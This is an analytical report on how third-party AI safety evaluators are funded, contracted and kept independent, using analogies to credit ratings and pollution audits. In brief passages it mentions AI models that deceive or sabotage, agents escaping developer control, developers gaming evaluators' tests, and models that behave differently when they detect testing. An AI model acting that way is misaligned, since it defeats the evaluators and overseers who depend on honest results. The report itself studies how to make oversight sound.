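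The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, though. Companies that pay an agency may also give it more private information, which may reveal that some borrowers are safer than it thought. Issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults after the change, relative to investor-paid ones, which gives this explanation some support. The comparison with Moody's can show that S&P became more generous, but not whether its new ratings were more accurate. The increase was limited to bonds with stronger conflicts of interest, which does seem suspicious, but private information may also be most useful for judging weak borrowers, so it could still explain the increase.

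Defaults are a better test of whether a company deserved its high rating. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to pressure it. Investors also paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Mählmann thinks companies may learn over time how to get a good rating. An AI developer that works with the same evaluator on several models could similarly learn how to do well on the evaluator's tests without making its models much safer, even if the evaluator reports everything honestly.

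Having someone else pay can introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investors who paid for them. The bias was weaker when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated. A donor or government that pays for AI evaluations may also hope for a particular result. Some donors fund this work because they are worried about AI, and an evaluator that depends on them may have a reason to make its findings sound alarming.

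In more recent ratings, neither way of paying is clearly better. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, by Qin and Zhou, compares Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. Of those three, S&P gave stricter and more accurate ratings than Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. An agency's methods and standards can evidently matter more than who pays it.

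### Companies that depend on a few customers

Buyer concentration can also affect whether an evaluator stays in business. American public companies have to disclose any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so researchers can compare suppliers that rely on a few customers with those that don't. Researchers usually measure this reliance by applying the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to each supplier's major customers, with shares written as fractions, so a supplier with a single customer scores 1.

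Patatoukas (2012), in *Customer-Base Concentration*, found that suppliers with more concentrated customers had higher accounting returns, although many economists had expected powerful customers to reduce their suppliers' profits. These suppliers had lower gross margins, as one would expect if big customers demand lower prices. But according to Fox Business' *More Customers Aren't Always Better, Survey Finds* (2012), they also spent less on selling and administration and kept less stock, which made up for the lower margins.

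Patatoukas looked only at suppliers that made an operating profit. A customer that demands steep discounts may push its supplier into a loss, so his sample could have left out the companies that concentration had hurt most. Irvine, Park and Yildizhan (2013), in *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle*, included loss-making companies. Of their 49,760 observations, each covering one company in one year between 1977 and 2007, 22% show an operating loss. They confirmed that concentration was associated with higher returns among profitable companies, but found that it was associated with lower returns in the full sample.

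Customer concentration did the most damage to young companies, those listed on the stock market for seven years or less. Irvine and his co-authors sorted these companies into five groups by concentration. The least concentrated group lost an average of 0.7% of its assets a year, and the most concentrated group lost 8.9%. Selling and administrative costs were 38% of sales in the least concentrated group and 69% in the most concentrated. For older companies, concentration had no significant effect on the return on assets after adjusting for size, growth and other differences.

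Young companies that relied on a few major customers were more likely to run into financial distress, which Irvine and colleagues attribute to spending that is useful for only one customer. A supplier that builds up staff and systems for a major customer can't easily cut them or use them elsewhere if the orders stop. If the relationship lasts, the same spending can make the work cheaper and eventually raise profits. Evaluators that build tools for a single developer face a similar hold-up problem.

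These studies can't prove that having few customers caused the losses, since a struggling company may have few customers because its product is poor. Companies that fail also drop out of the data, so the older group consists of survivors and may make relying on few customers look safer than it is. And a company's years on the stock market only roughly indicate how long it has worked with a particular customer.

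Most AI evaluators would still resemble the young companies more than the mature ones. An evaluator with four equal customers would score 0.25, while the sample average is 0.10. It would also not get some of the savings that helped Patatoukas's suppliers, because it has no inventory to reduce. But the average company in the sample was worth $806 million, and many evaluators are nonprofits whose donors can cover a loss. The sample also excludes sales to governments, which are among the evaluators' main customers. A steady public contract might make an evaluator safer than a company in the sample with the same score.

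### How far the comparison with AI goes

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because pollution has an agreed measure. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and the law sets a limit on emissions. Some AI tests come close to this. OpenAI and SecureBio, for example, got similar scores when they ran the same virology exam on GPT-6 Astra. An independent body could re-check a sample of such results and pay evaluators for accuracy.

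Much of the other work has no right answer to check results against. Two teams of biologists who question a model by hand may honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Paying for accuracy would be difficult in such cases and could push evaluators towards exams with fixed answers, which are easier to check but may reveal less about what a malicious user could do.

Access is probably the bigger difference. Gujarat's plants faced closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they didn't submit an audit, though around 30% of the sample still didn't submit one in a given year. A frontier developer can usually refuse to let an outsider test an unreleased model. Even if a central fund chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as METR does today. Re-checks would have the same problem, because a second team would need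 access to the same version of the model.

Random assignment also requires interchangeable evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors offered more capacity than the experiment could use. But only a few AI evaluators can test for dangerous virology or advanced hacking, so a random draw might have just one or two candidates.

Even honest reports might not change what developers do. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because they were likely to face severe penalties. An AI developer has much less reason to respond to a bad report if no regulator will act on it and its customers don't care.

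The 80% fall in false reports is also a poor forecast of how much AI evaluation could improve. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently making up readings, so they had a lot of room to improve. There is no comparable evidence of fabrication among the leading AI evaluators, and some publish unfavourable results under their own names. Bond ratings are probably a closer comparison, because they depend on expert judgement and the agencies have reputations to protect. The change in 1974 seems to have made S&P's ratings slightly more generous.

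A bias of that size would be almost impossible to spot in a single AI safety report. Researchers could see it in bond ratings because two agencies with different sources of income had rated the same bonds. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for two evaluators, one paid by the developer and one by somebody else, to test the same version of a model with the same access.

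## Counts of published evaluations: who tests and what gets tested

Paired tests of that kind would be the best evidence on whether money affects AI evaluators' findings. Without such tests, researchers have counted published evaluations and looked at who ran them, who paid for them and which risks they covered.

### Who is behind the tests in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study, traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to their evaluators and funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% are internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card.

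The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. The rest of the money comes largely from the same few foundations, companies and governments. The study finds that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

The comparison with chance matters because even random assignment would give some funders more evaluations than others. Suppose 20 funders paid for 166 evaluations. If their shares were equal, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be 500. If each evaluation were assigned to a funder at random, the index would average about 557. A figure well above that would suggest that chance alone did not produce the concentration.

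But a lottery in which every funder has an equal chance is a weak comparison, because large foundations give more grants than small ones in any field. The result supports the idea that few organisations pay for outside testing, but it doesn't show that this market is more concentrated than funding for other kinds of research.

Many of the recurring funders are donors or governments, which complicates the view that developers are the main buyers. A donor that supports an evaluator's general work may not have chosen any of its tests. Even one small grant to a busy evaluator can link the donor to tests in many system cards.

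### Citations are a poor measure of sales

A system card may cite a short exam and a six-week investigation once each. Suppose one evaluator sells eight exams at $20,000 each and another sells one investigation for $500,000. If each is cited once, the first evaluator has 89% of the citations but 24% of the revenue. We therefore can't use the funding map to work out what share of evaluators' income comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeAngelo's argument about independence depends on that share.

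Researchers also have to decide what makes an evaluation "outside". OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's virology exam on GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's run is an outside evaluation by any definition, but OpenAI's is outside only if researchers classify evaluations by who wrote the questions rather than who ran them.

The 68% is a share of the tests that developers chose to cite. Developers probably run many more tests in-house than they publish, and some outside tests appear only in the evaluator's own report or nowhere. Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. If outsiders ran ten tests and five found serious problems, the developer could cite four of the reassuring results and only one of the bad ones. Readers would then see problems in 20% of the cited tests instead of 50% of all ten, and counting the published tests wouldn't reveal the difference.

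The counts also leave out tests that never took place because a developer refused access or an evaluator turned down the work over poor terms. They don't include fees either, so they can't be used to check whether evaluators are paid the low prices that monopsony theory predicts.

The share of tests done by outsiders also depends heavily on which published results are counted. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation, has collected 134,652 published benchmark results, and third parties reported 92% of them. Outsiders can run a benchmark on a released model without asking anyone, and a single leaderboard can add thousands of results. But according to EvalEval, 78% of the results leave out at least one relevant detail of the set-up, so nobody can independently repeat them.

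Together, these two counts suggest that the shortage of outside tests is among unreleased models. Those tests depend most on the developer's permission, and they are also the ones that could still affect a release.

### Which social effects go unreported

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, counted a different kind of evaluation, covering bias, offensive or harmful content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, nearly all of which came wholly or partly from third parties.

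The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on every topic. A report that didn't mention an evaluation got 0, and a vague remark such as "we check for bias" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation got 2, and a result with enough detail for readers to understand it got 3. The scores measure how fully a developer reported its tests, so a detailed report of a bad test could still get a 3.

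For four large developers, the average scores in a sample of their reports were:

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
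| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Labour conditions got the least attention. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned them, and third parties hardly covered them either. Outsiders can test whether a model produces stereotypes by asking it questions, but they can't find out how much a contractor paid its data labellers or how much electricity a training run used unless someone discloses those figures.

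Third-party evaluations scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. These averages are hard to compare because the two groups were selected differently. The researchers found the third-party papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, whether or not the report covered bias. The scores show that detailed outside work exists on several topics that developers treat briefly, but not that outsiders would write better reports if they had to cover every topic.

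Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The evidence on bias is more mixed. Scores fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 1.09 in the third, their highest since early 2023. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few unusually good reports could have produced the recovery.

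Interviews with ten people from model developers suggest some reasons for these gaps. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies don't report on the environment because they don't want to look bad. By contrast, offensive content gets a lot of attention because business customers worry about embarrassment.

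This roughly fits the bargaining model's prediction, since a harm that falls on data labellers or the climate may not hurt the developer much. However, the interviewees were mainly explaining what companies test and publish themselves, so their answers are only indirect evidence about what companies buy from outsiders. The sample was also small and unrepresentative of smaller organisations. Some topics are hard to measure, and interviewees complained of a lack of good methods and research staff.

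The study discloses a possible conflict of interest, since its authors include staff of Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which have released some of the models. Neither organization scored well, with averages of 0.43 and 0.61 respectively.

Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those covered other risks, such as biosecurity, so we can't tell from their study whether outsiders spend more effort on bias or on bioweapons. The study does show that many outsiders choose topics that have little to do with catastrophe when they are free to choose and can test without a developer's help.

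### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary to tell readers who carried out an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. To see how much of this was already public, the researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, giving 2 for full information on a point, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

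The reports described the technical work reasonably well, averaging 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 on access and resources, and their lowest average was 0.15, on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only 3 of the 20 reports mentioned selection, payment or conflicts of interest at all, and they mostly did so for people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not for the evaluators.

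Those three reports all came from developers. The sample's seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American state institutes all scored zero on selection and payment. The evaluators weren't necessarily hiding anything. UK AISI is a government body, and information about METR's funding was available elsewhere. One of the ten experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that evaluators leave out such details because they lack time or think the technical description is enough.

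Still, the omissions weaken one of the main protections described in economic theory, because readers can't easily penalise a lenient evaluator if they don't know who paid, what the evaluator had asked to test, or how much time it had. Several of the experts said people judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their past work. That may work in a small field where people know each other, but it doesn't help legislators or insurers much.

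Official guidance didn't call for much more disclosure. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Of these, 8 required or recommended disclosing matters such as selection and payment, and only 2 did so for access and resources.

Some of these results are out of date. By 2026, SecureBio's public reports stated whether the developer had covered the cost, and METR had publicly acknowledged using developers' models for free. Both would probably score better on the same survey today. Without a new count, it's hard to say whether other evaluators have improved too.

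### Outside tests in recent system cards

A few recent examples give a better sense of what outsiders do for developers:

| Model | Outside organisation | Risk | Access or contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Four days with several versions, including one trained to answer any request |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Irregular | Cyberattacks | Ran 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
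| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Tested the model before release, including how often it refused dangerous requests |
| An Anthropic model (2025) | SecureBio, FutureHouse, Faculty and others | Biology | Provided tests or helped with them |
| Another developer's model (2025) | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Ran all the developer's reported tests for deception |

The two rows from 2025 come from reviews of developers' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Outside work can closely follow a developer's own policy. The institute lists the Anthropic tests, for example, by the safety level they help to assess. One group, which includes a SecureBio test and short computational biology tasks from Faculty, tests whether a model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research,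 the kind of ability that would require Anthropic's ASL-4 safeguards.

OpenAI's policy likewise sets risk levels for biology and cyberattacks, the subjects that SecureBio and Irregular tested on Astra. In these cases, the developer had already identified the risk in its policy, and outsiders helped determine how serious it was.

The Apollo tests are different because the outside evaluator added a whole subject, deception, to the published evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, the developer reported no other tests for it.

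Five examples are too few to show how strongly outside tests cluster, especially since SecureBio appears in three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a roughly similar pattern, in which outside assessments typically examine how a system works and performs, or specific risks such as bias and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because that list includes bias, outside tests probably focus most on catastrophic risks when they are done with developers before a release.

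Outside evaluators have also mostly tested models rather than the companies that run them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems. An evaluator might learn that a model can write malicious code without learning whether the developer would notice if the model did so on the company's own computers. Developers' safety policies often depend on such internal safeguards, so outside tests can cover the risks named in a policy without showing whether the company's protections work.

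### Why these risks and not others

Developers have the most direct influence on what outsiders test before a release. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, most of these tests happen only when a developer requests or agrees to them. The Frontier Model Forum says the right mix of outside assessments depends partly on how close a model is to the developer's capability thresholds and on what expertise the company already has. If developers follow that advice, outside tests will concentrate on risks that have thresholds.

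Developers may also buy evaluations for publicity. Leicht argues that evidence of scheming or advanced planning supports OpenAI's claim to be on the way to human-level AI. He worries that if developers use alarming results as publicity, people will get used to them and start to suspect evaluators of collaborating. But publicity can't easily explain why developers would buy tests of dangerous biology, where an alarming result can hurt them.

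Developers can hire only from existing evaluators, many of which chose their subject for their own reasons. In *Third-Party Evals*, Pour (2024), who runs the small company Harmony Intelligence, says that its four research engineers worked only on catastrophic risks. Donors often have similar concerns. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, warns that AI could be used in cyberwarfare, help people make bioweapons, or escape human oversight. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* claims that evaluation groups attract staff and funders who fear human extinction but don't want to say so publicly. The essay is openly hostile to these groups, so its account of people's motives deserves some caution.

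METR is perhaps the best evidence that developers' money doesn't fully explain what gets tested. Donors pay for most of its work, yet it concentrates on whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. Developers can still block some of its plans by refusing access.

Or perhaps everyone is worried about the same serious dangers. An AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions of people, so it makes sense to look for that danger before releasing a model. The European Commission has no model to sell, yet it is paying SecureBio to adapt its biology tests. That suggests biology would get attention even if developers had no say, although the Commission draws on the same small group of specialists as the companies.

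Developers' control over access and information seems to explain what goes untested better than severity does. One interviewee in the Reuel study attributed the silence on environmental costs to companies' fear of looking bad, and nobody quoted said that the costs had become less important. Severity also wouldn't explain why outsiders rarely examine internal safeguards, since a failure there could be as dangerous as a failure in the model.

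Most likely, the severity of the risks and the interests of donors put biology, hacking and loss of control at the top of the list, and developers decide how far outsiders can investigate them. A count of citations can't separate these influences, because a biology test adds one to the total whether a developer requested it, a donor funded it, or an evaluator insisted on it.

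## Contract terms, evaluators' policies and a survey of the parties

Unlike the counts, contracts can show who has the power to withhold a result, but few are public. According to NPR, evaluators and developers have no uniform rules, so each pair has to work out its own terms. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test its models before release. The excerpts give one buyer's terms, which we can compare with the rules evaluators have adopted for themselves.

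### OpenAI's contract terms

In the excerpts, the evaluator is the "Supplier" and its results are "Supplier Work Product". Depending on the contract, the evaluator either retains the right to use this work for research, academic publication and education, or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. OpenAI would only need to license the work back if it owned it, so at least some evaluators seem to hand over ownership of their findings.

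The evaluator can't use the work product commercially, so it couldn't sell an insurer a detailed account of how easily a model's safeguards fail, even if the insurer wanted to buy one. The developer therefore remains the only paying customer for the test. It is unclear from the excerpts whether the work product includes software that the evaluator wrote for the test. If it does, the evaluator might also be unable to use that software in paid work for another developer. That would make the hold-up problem worse, because the evaluator couldn't spread the cost of its tools over several customers.

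The evaluator must also protect OpenAI's confidential information. The contract defines this broadly to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology, customers and research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. It exempts anything that was already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully got from someone else. For example, SecureBio's existing exam questions wouldn't become confidential just because SecureBio ran them on an OpenAI model.

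Secrecy about the terms may help explain why Staufer and colleagues found so little about payment in evaluation reports. An evaluator with a contract like this one would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had charged. SecureBio discloses whether a developer covered its costs, so either OpenAI allows this disclosure or SecureBio has different terms.

Results from unreleased models are confidential too. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so this restriction can lapse for the launch version as soon as customers get it. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots of a model. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra, which ordinary customers can't use. Tests of such versions often reveal the most about a model's dangerous abilities, but under these terms, results from this one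 would stay confidential after Astra's launch unless OpenAI agreed to release them.

Finally, the evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. This goes further than a redaction right, which lets a developer remove particular material from a report, because OpenAI can block the whole publication. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the review to those purposes. It also sets no deadline for an answer and no procedure for settling disagreements.

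Another excerpt is less restrictive: it ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a generally available version. It refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" instead of a "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement, and paid evaluators may not get the same terms. Two years is also a long time for an AI model. Under such a term, what SecureBio learned in confidence when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 would stay confidential until April 2028, though OpenAI had released two newer flagship models by September 2026.

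### Does OpenAI use its power to block reports?

The excerpts show what OpenAI is allowed to do, which may be quite different from what it does. Some criticism has been published. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after it reviewed them, and SecureBio published its unfavourable result about GPT-5.6 Sol.

To find out how many findings go unpublished, we would need to know how many drafts OpenAI had delayed, changed or rejected. Evaluators may not be free to disclose that number, because their unpublished findings and the terms that kept them from publishing are confidential. A developer could also influence a report without rejecting it. An evaluator that knows its customer must approve the text may cut a harsh sentence before submitting the draft, and nobody outside the evaluator would know.

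OpenAI has sometimes disclosed disagreements itself. When outsiders criticised its method for testing gpt-oss, the company published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It did this voluntarily, and nothing in the excerpts would require it to do so again.

### What a flat fee leaves open

OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, which can be direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both. Some decline it on principle. The compensation doesn't depend on the results, but an evaluator's future income can, because the developer decides whether to hire it again after reading its report.

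Suppose an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, and it makes a profit of $30,000 on each test. It has a 90% chance of being hired for the next model after a favourable report and a 60% chance after a critical one. Suppose also that all its later reports are favourable, and that it loses the customer for good the first time it isn't rehired. If it is hired for the next model, it can expect to do ten tests on average, including that one. A favourable report today therefore brings an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9 further tests, and a critical report brings 0.6 × 10 = 6. The critical report costs the evaluator an expected $90,000, the profit on three tests.

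An evaluator whose fees barely cover its costs has little profit to lose. But a small organisation would still have to find other work for its staff, and losing access might hurt it more than losing the fees.

It would also be hard to prove that a developer was punishing critics, because developers can have good reasons to change evaluators, such as a lower price, better security or a new risk to examine. Even if developers rehired the evaluator after 18 of 20 favourable reports but only 12 of 20 critical ones, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. With so few developers and evaluators, collecting even 40 comparable reports could take years.

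A developer could deal with much of this by committing to use the same evaluator for its next several models. The evaluator would then not risk losing the developer's business over a critical report until the contract came up for renewal. OpenAI acknowledges that good outside testing needs stable funding, but the excerpts contain no such commitment.

### METR's refusal of payment

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says that independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the research it considers most promising, so for METR the policy protects its choice of topics as well as its conclusions.

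The policy is less absolute than it sounds. METR doesn't count its free tokens as funding, but they are compensation by OpenAI's definition, which includes free or subsidised use of its models. A developer that withdrew the tokens could also disrupt METR research unrelated to that developer's models.

Free tokens have advantages over cash. METR can't pay salaries with them, so it is less likely to hire staff it could keep only with the developers' help. And any evaluator of a frontier model has to use that model, so an evaluator that refused free use would have to pay the developer. For long tests of AI agents, that could take up money donated for research.

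METR's policy is to reduce its conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. It has also published principles for its work with AI companies. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on the developer. Readers who learn that METR uses a developer's tokens, for example, still can't tell whether this affected the report.

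METR's gift rule, as published on its website, mentions employees of frontier developers but not shareholders who work elsewhere. Such a shareholder could have far more money at stake in a developer's success than most of its employees do.

### SecureBio's and Apollo's rules

SecureBio, which accepts some fees, relies instead on its rule that developers can't remove unfavourable findings. It withholds some information itself, mainly details that could help someone cause harm and developers' protected intellectual property. When it removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. This seems a sensible compromise, since readers can learn that a gap matters without seeing the dangerous detail.

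SecureBio keeps some test questions private so that a developer can't train a model on them and get a misleading score. Developers can help keep the questions private. OpenAI says it provides "zero-data retention" where needed, meaning it doesn't store what passes between the evaluator and the model.

SecureBio's rule on unfavourable findings is hard to reconcile with a contract that requires OpenAI's approval for every publication. Perhaps SecureBio negotiated different terms, or perhaps both sides understand that OpenAI won't withhold approval to suppress bad results. The GPT-5.6 Sol report is consistent with either explanation. If SecureBio is relying on an understanding, its protection depends on OpenAI's goodwill and could end with a change of management.

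Apollo Research published its own norms on 26 November 2025, a week after OpenAI released its excerpts. The norms cover security, conflicts of interest and how Apollo communicates its research, including how it manages sensitive information. Describing tests of whether models deceive people is a delicate matter, because an alarming account of an ambiguous result can bring publicity, while a very cautious one might please the developer. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. Such a company can have shareholders, and a conflict policy would then need to cover their interests too.

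By September 2026, Apollo was asking developers to give evaluators the same access as employees. It argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught incidents like that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also published principles under which evaluators would assess a developer's specific claims and report on them publicly. An evaluator with that much access would learn many more secrets, so a broad confidentiality clause would cover a much larger part of its findings. Employee-level access is therefore hard to combine with public reporting unless developers also change their contracts.

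### AEF-1 and what it leaves out

An evaluator that is alone in insisting on good terms risks losing the job to a less demanding one. A common standard can reduce that risk. If every qualified evaluator refuses to work without editorial control, the developer has to accept the condition or do without an independent opinion. This only works if nearly all qualified evaluators take part, which is more realistic in a field with a few dozen organisations than in one with thousands.

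AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the main attempt so far to set terms for outside evaluations. According to Dave and colleagues, it covers access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal, in which someone with a conflict of interest steps aside. Recusal can leave a small evaluator short of staff. SecureBio had three biologists question GPT-5.5, so one recusal would have removed a third of that team.

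AEF-1 binds the evaluators that adopt it but gives them no power over developers. SecureBio follows the standard, yet had far less time with Astra than the standard recommends.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job with equity and four times his salary. The brother also worries that he won't be invited back if he writes a bad report.

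The story is a caricature, but Bak-Coleman identifies specific gaps in the standard. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the tested company owns part of the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In his view, the standard is also too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

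Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A rule could require staff to report any job offer from a developer and leave the project until they had turned it down. Donors could disclose large holdings in AI companies. A ban on recent employees would be harder, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned how at a frontier developer, and the field is already short of staff.

Bak-Coleman's more fundamental objection is that AEF-1 can't prevent a developer from using the promise of later access to influence a current evaluation. That is probably true of any standard that only evaluators sign, since the developer decides who gets access next time. The objection also applies to METR, which has no fees to lose but could still lose access.

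The AI Evaluator Forum's newer conditions are addressed to developers as well. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, about evaluators who work inside a company. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They say frontier developers shouldn't own or govern an evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell AI tools, so it would seem to fall short of the condition on other business.

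The letter also rules out "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". On a strict reading, another contract given in return for a mild report would count as such a reward. But a developer is unlikely to give that as its reason, so the condition would be difficult to enforce.

Another condition is that developers should bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements with one another or with the company's employees. That could be more useful than a longer list of forbidden relationships. If two evaluators examine the same safeguards and only one finds a serious weakness, readers have a reason to ask why. The comparison is less revealing if both depend on the same developer for future work. The letter also calls for openness about methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the evaluation, whereas OpenAI's excerpts make the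 terms of the agreement confidential.

### The developers' side

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member developers use outside assessments. In some, the assessor only checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it draws safety conclusions from the results. In others, the assessor applies its own methods or tries to break the safeguards.

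An evaluator that only checks the developer's work needs less freedom, but it is also less likely to find a risk the developer overlooked. It might discover that a biology exam measures textbook knowledge instead of the skills needed to make a weapon, but it is less likely to ask whether the developer should have tested for something else entirely. The Forum suggests that checking the developer's work may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while those closer to one might benefit from independent methods too. That seems reasonable if the developer's own tests reliably show how close the model is.

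The Forum wants developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It also wants assessors to show that they can protect confidential information before they receive any. The concern is legitimate, because someone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without its safeguards. But an assessor often doesn't know which document it needs until it has seen several others, and a developer is poorly placed to judge what an investigation of itself requires. Assessors also have to pay for strong security before they win their first contract, which favours large firms over small nonprofits.

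The Forum has a looser idea of independence than the evaluators do. It lists independence of judgment among the features of a good assessment, but thinks a developer's own staff can carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Such staff could find technical mistakes and would have far better access than most outsiders, but they would still work for the company that wants to release the model.

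The Forum's basic principles are rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and security. They don't cover who pays the assessor or who controls the report. The Forum does call for sustainable funding, warning that the field can't reach the depth and scale it needs without clear economic models.

| Organisation | Payment | Publication | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Offers money or model use to all assessors, whatever they find | Requires written approval in its sample supplier terms | Public or production-ready models by default, more when a test needs it |
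| METR | Takes free tokens but no money from AI companies | Discloses remaining conflicts in its assessments | Depends on what developers grant |
| SecureBio | Takes fees from some companies, whatever it finds | Doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results | Asks for a near-final version and one without safeguards |
| AI Evaluator Forum, on embedded work | No reward that depends on findings, and no other significant business | Evaluator has full editorial control | Evaluator discloses what it could see |
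| Frontier Model Forum | Wants sustainable funding, with no rule on who pays | Wants protocols for sharing findings and protecting company secrets | Minimum information necessary |

The developer and the evaluators in the table all reject pay that depends on the result, which is the point on which they agree most. They disagree most about publication. A developer loses little by promising a flat fee, but if it gives up control over publication, a damaging report could appear in the week of a launch.

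### Asking the parties what they think

Evals-Consensus, also called AI Evaluation Consensus, used the Delphi method to study which practices people in the field agree on. In this method, participants answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The 2026 survey had two rounds and 121 participants in four groups: academics and civil society, industry, auditors and evaluators, and state institutes and regulators.

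AI Evaluation (2026), a monthly newsletter, describes the protocol as pre-registered. Committing to a method in advance makes it harder for the organisers to change the definition of consensus after seeing the answers. The newsletter also invited readers to volunteer. People who volunteer for a project on better evaluation probably care about it more than most of their colleagues, so the participants may not be typical of their groups.

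*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review of the research literature that collected useful evaluation practices for a Delphi survey. Two reviewers worked on each step to limit bias, but the paper acknowledges that much of the process still relied on subjective judgment, and that the focus on highly cited work may have left out newer or marginal ideas. The review could easily miss a proposal to change who pays evaluators if few researchers had written about it yet.

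In June 2026, AI Evaluation reported that the project had issued its first guidance, along with a public statement signed by people and organisations around the world. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discusses problems behind the guidance, including unclear reports, models trained to pass particular tests, and models that behave differently when they detect testing.

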